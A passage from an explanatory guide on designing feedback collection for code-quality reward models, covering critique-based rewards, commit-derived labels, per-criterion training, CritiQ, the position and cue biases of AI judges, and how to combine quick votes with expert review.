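Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with HelpSteer3 in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a flawed critique in about 34% of the cases where its choice was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26%, and one small model in 44%. Training that rewards every correct choice also rewards those with flawed critiques.

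Their training method works as follows:

1. The model writes a critique of the two answers and names the better one.
2. If it names the wrong one, it gets no reward.
3. If it names the right one, it gets 1 point.
4. Another language model picks out the main arguments in the model's critique and in the human's. If they overlap enough, the model earns a bonus.

Two small models trained with this bonus did better on new HelpSteer3 pairs than the same models trained on correct choices alone. The advantage stabilized after about 70 training steps.

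The two studies used the reasons differently. In the study where reasons did harm, the model had to reproduce one person's free-form explanation, including its wording and minor complaints. In the other, the model wrote its own critique, and the human's text served only to check the critique's main points. This probably explains much of the difference in their results, although the studies also used different data and models.

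On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound only 49% of the time without help. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's critique.

Reasons are slow to write, which limits how many a team can collect. Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced the need for them by training a second model on the examples that had human critiques. This model learned to predict the bonus and supplied it for examples without critiques. The researchers report results comparable with using human critiques throughout. For the invented project, this suggests asking for reasons on a small part of the collection. Five hours would yield 150 votes with reasons, and the other 20 hours would still yield 7,200 quick ones.

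An edit gives more information than a reason because it shows what the better code looks like. It also provides a comparison between the code before and after the change. Editing takes longer than voting, but programmers already edit code as part of their work. Paul and colleagues built much of their training data for *Themis* from such changes on GitHub. They used classifiers to find commits (saved changes) that seemed to improve one attribute, such as security, and had several language models agree on the purpose of each change. Another model then wrote a request that the code could plausibly satisfy.

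Preference labels inferred from code changes take no rater time, and the people who made the changes knew the whole program. The main weakness of these labels is that someone has to infer why the programmer made the change. If a programmer's commit message describes the new version of a function as tidier when it is merely different, the dataset may contain a preference that nobody holds.

### Judging several criteria at once

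Separate labels for readability, correctness and security would remove the problem of raters who vote "bad" for unrelated reasons. Paul and colleagues tested how much a reward model gains from knowing which criterion a label refers to. In most of its training, their model read an instruction that named the criterion along with the two pieces of code. They then retrained the eight-billion-parameter version without these instructions, and on single criteria. These are the shares of test pairs for which each version preferred the right code:

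| Training | Correctness | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria, with instructions | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| All five criteria, without instructions | 91% | 82% | 92% |
| Correctness pairs only | 90% | 62% | 76% |
| Readability and maintainability pairs only | 77% | 71% | 68% |

Naming the criterion helped most with readability and maintainability, where it added four percentage points. A model trained on correctness alone scored not far above chance on readability, so a team can't expect labels for one attribute to work for the other.

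The full model beat every single-criterion model, even on that model's own criterion. Paul and colleagues suggest that learning one criterion helps the model judge the others. Part of the gain may come from more data, since the single-criterion models trained on only a fraction of the pairs.

Separate labels require more questions per snippet. Sergeyuk and colleagues' 12-part checklist, described earlier, made voting slow without producing much agreement. A quicker option is to ask for a category only after a "bad" vote, with one key each for "hard to read", "wrong", "slow" and "unsafe". If 48% of the invented project's 9,000 votes are "bad" and each extra key press takes two seconds, this adds 2.4 hours to the 25. The team would have to check in a pilot whether raters vote "good" to avoid the extra step.

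Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, avoid asking people about criteria at all. They work the criteria out from a few comparisons. Their aim was to select good Python files for training a language model, and the method needed only 25 pairs in which a human expert had picked the better file:

1. The system starts with criteria from a list of 342 that the researchers had extracted from published papers.
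2. For each criterion, a language model compares the files in every pair by that criterion alone. It may decline if the criterion doesn't apply.
3. A stronger model keeps the criteria that match the experts' choices, rewrites the middling ones and replaces the worst. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. The surviving criteria vote on 25,000 new pairs.
5. A small reward model trains on the results.

The reward model matched people's choices on 90% of 193 test pairs, compared with 82% when the researchers asked the language model directly which file was better. Putting all the criteria into a single prompt gave 84%, so taking a separate vote on each criterion helped.

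The test was easy because the researchers kept only pairs on which three people had independently agreed. The criteria may be much less accurate on code that programmers disagree about. Selecting from so many criteria with so few pairs is also risky. A useless criterion would match at least 18 of 25 choices about 2% of the time, so if a team tried all 342, about seven could look good by luck. However, the final set did better than chance on the separate test pairs.

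The selected files made better training material. Guo and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter model on them, and it solved 39% of the problems in HumanEval, compared with 32% after training on a random selection, though HumanEval doesn't measure readability.

### AI judges

An AI judge can label a thousand snippets for a tiny fraction of what human raters cost, and it doesn't get tired. It may also be about as good as one quick rater. In Wang and Barr's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's readability scores matched human ratings about as closely as a typical person's ratings matched the group average in studies by Buse and Weimer and by Dorn, although the three studies aren't strictly comparable.

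Nine runs of the same AI judge can't replace nine people, though, because the runs mostly repeat the same errors. Even using different models may not help as much as using different people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and warn that this may reflect a shared bias.

Mittal and colleagues compared 13 AI judges with developers' real choices in three settings. These were code completions from Copilot Arena, edits that developers had requested in an editor, and coding questions to a chatbot, with about 500 pairs in each. The researchers showed every pair to each judge twice, reversing the order the second time, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first or last.

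The best judges matched developers' choices 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, but this counts only the pairs on which a judge gave the same answer in both orders. A team has to label the other pairs too. The table adds what would happen if it tossed a coin for them, and how often a majority of other people matched the developer on 30 pairs:

| Setting | Best judge, consistent answers only | Best judge with coin tosses | Majority of other people |
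|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68% | 65% | 83% |
| Requested edit | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| Chatbot answer | 67% | 64% | 70% |

People did better in every setting, but 30 pairs are too few to show by how much. For chatbot answers, the true human figure could plausibly be between 52% and 83%. People who hadn't written the request also often disagreed with the developer who had, so part of the judges' difficulty is guessing what somebody else wanted. All 13 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

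The study's explanation of why judges and developers differ is more useful to a labelling project. The researchers listed criteria on which answers differed, had a language model mark which answer in each pair did better on each criterion, and fitted one regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. Judges and developers gave significantly different weight to eight criteria. With requested edits, judges gave too little weight to clear code and seemed to treat the job as finished once the change was made. With chatbot answers, they favoured long explanations, while developers preferred solutions that fitted their particular problem.

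One example involved a function that counts, for each day, how long a share price has gone without being exceeded. One completion handled every day in the same loop, and the other set the first day's value explicitly before the loop. Five of the eight judges that gave consistent answers preferred the shorter, single-loop version, but the developer chose the other. A reward model trained on the judges' labels would learn to prefer code that this developer had rejected.

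The wording around the code also affects AI judges' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the judge's instructions, such as a claim that an authority favoured one option, while keeping the pairs of programs the same. Cues that pointed to the right answer raised accuracy, and those that pointed to the wrong one often lowered it sharply. When a GPT-based judge had to choose the better set of tests, a distracting remark cut its accuracy from 77% to 63%. The anchoring experiments showed that similar hints can sway human raters, but a cue in an AI judge's instructions affects every label.

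A team that uses an AI judge should therefore settle the judge's instructions in advance, show it every pair in both orders, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels. The judge is most useful for scoring a large pool of snippets before people see them. The invented team used a crude readability metric to find bad functions for its sample, and an AI judge would probably have found a wider variety of faults.

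### Quick votes first, then experts

Binary votes can also be combined with richer feedback. The most common way is to collect quick votes on every snippet, then pay experts to study the ones raters disagree on. How useful this is depends on why raters make mistakes.

Two earlier calculations for the invented project show this. In both, raters are right 70% of the time on average, but in one their mistakes are independent and in the other most of them misjudge the same 200 hard snippets. Suppose the team spends two more minutes on every snippet that split five to four. It can buy 12 more quick votes or one careful look by an expert who is right 90% of the time:

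| | Independent mistakes | 200 hard snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets that split five to four | 245 | 177 |
| Wrong labels after nine votes each | 99 | 173 |
| Wrong labels after 12 more votes on each split snippet | 41 | 168 |
| Wrong labels after an expert look at each split snippet | 50 | 120 |

If raters' mistakes are independent, collecting more quick votes works better than using the expert, who would also charge more. If raters tend to miss the same problems, the extra votes help very little, while the expert removes 53 wrong labels. Experts are worth paying because they can find problems that hurried raters miss, so the team should give them the tools and context to do so, including the task description and a way to run the code.

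Even then, 120 wrong labels remain in the second case, about 100 of them on snippets where a clear majority chose the wrong answer. Experts who read only disputed snippets would miss these, so the team also has its three careful programmers read 100 random snippets on which the raters mostly agreed. If the programmers' joint verdict is nearly always right, they should find about three wrong labels when mistakes are independent and about 12 when raters share a blind spot. If they find close to 12, the team should spend less on votes and more on careful reading.

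Quick votes can also be combined with other kinds of feedback. Raters can use votes to pick out several acceptable solutions to a task and then compare those solutions with each other, since votes alone are worst at telling them apart. Written reasons are best saved for the snippets that experts study, because the experts have already spent the time needed to find the fault.

| Purpose | Attribute | Human time available | Format |
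|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a large pool into code to keep and code to drop | Readability | Tens of hours | Good-or-bad votes, with several raters per snippet |
| Train a model to rank solutions to the same task | Readability and maintainability | Tens of hours | Pairwise choices with their strength, and a "neither is acceptable" button |
| Separate fair code from excellent code | Maintainability | Hundreds of hours | Ratings, averaged over several raters |
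| Train a reward model that explains its verdicts | Any fault a reader can describe | Hundreds of hours | Pairwise choices, with written reasons on a part of them |
| Label code when there are hardly any raters | Readability and general style | A few hours | A few dozen careful comparisons to find criteria, then an AI judge that applies them |
| Find code that gives wrong results or runs slowly | Correctness and efficiency | A few hours to check the tests | Tests and a profiler |
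| Find code that an attacker could misuse | Security | Tens of expert hours | An analyser, with an expert to check its warnings |
| Build a reliable test set for a reward model | Overall quality | About 25 hours of votes and 10 to 20 of expert time | Quick votes on everything, then experts on the split snippets and a random sample of the rest |
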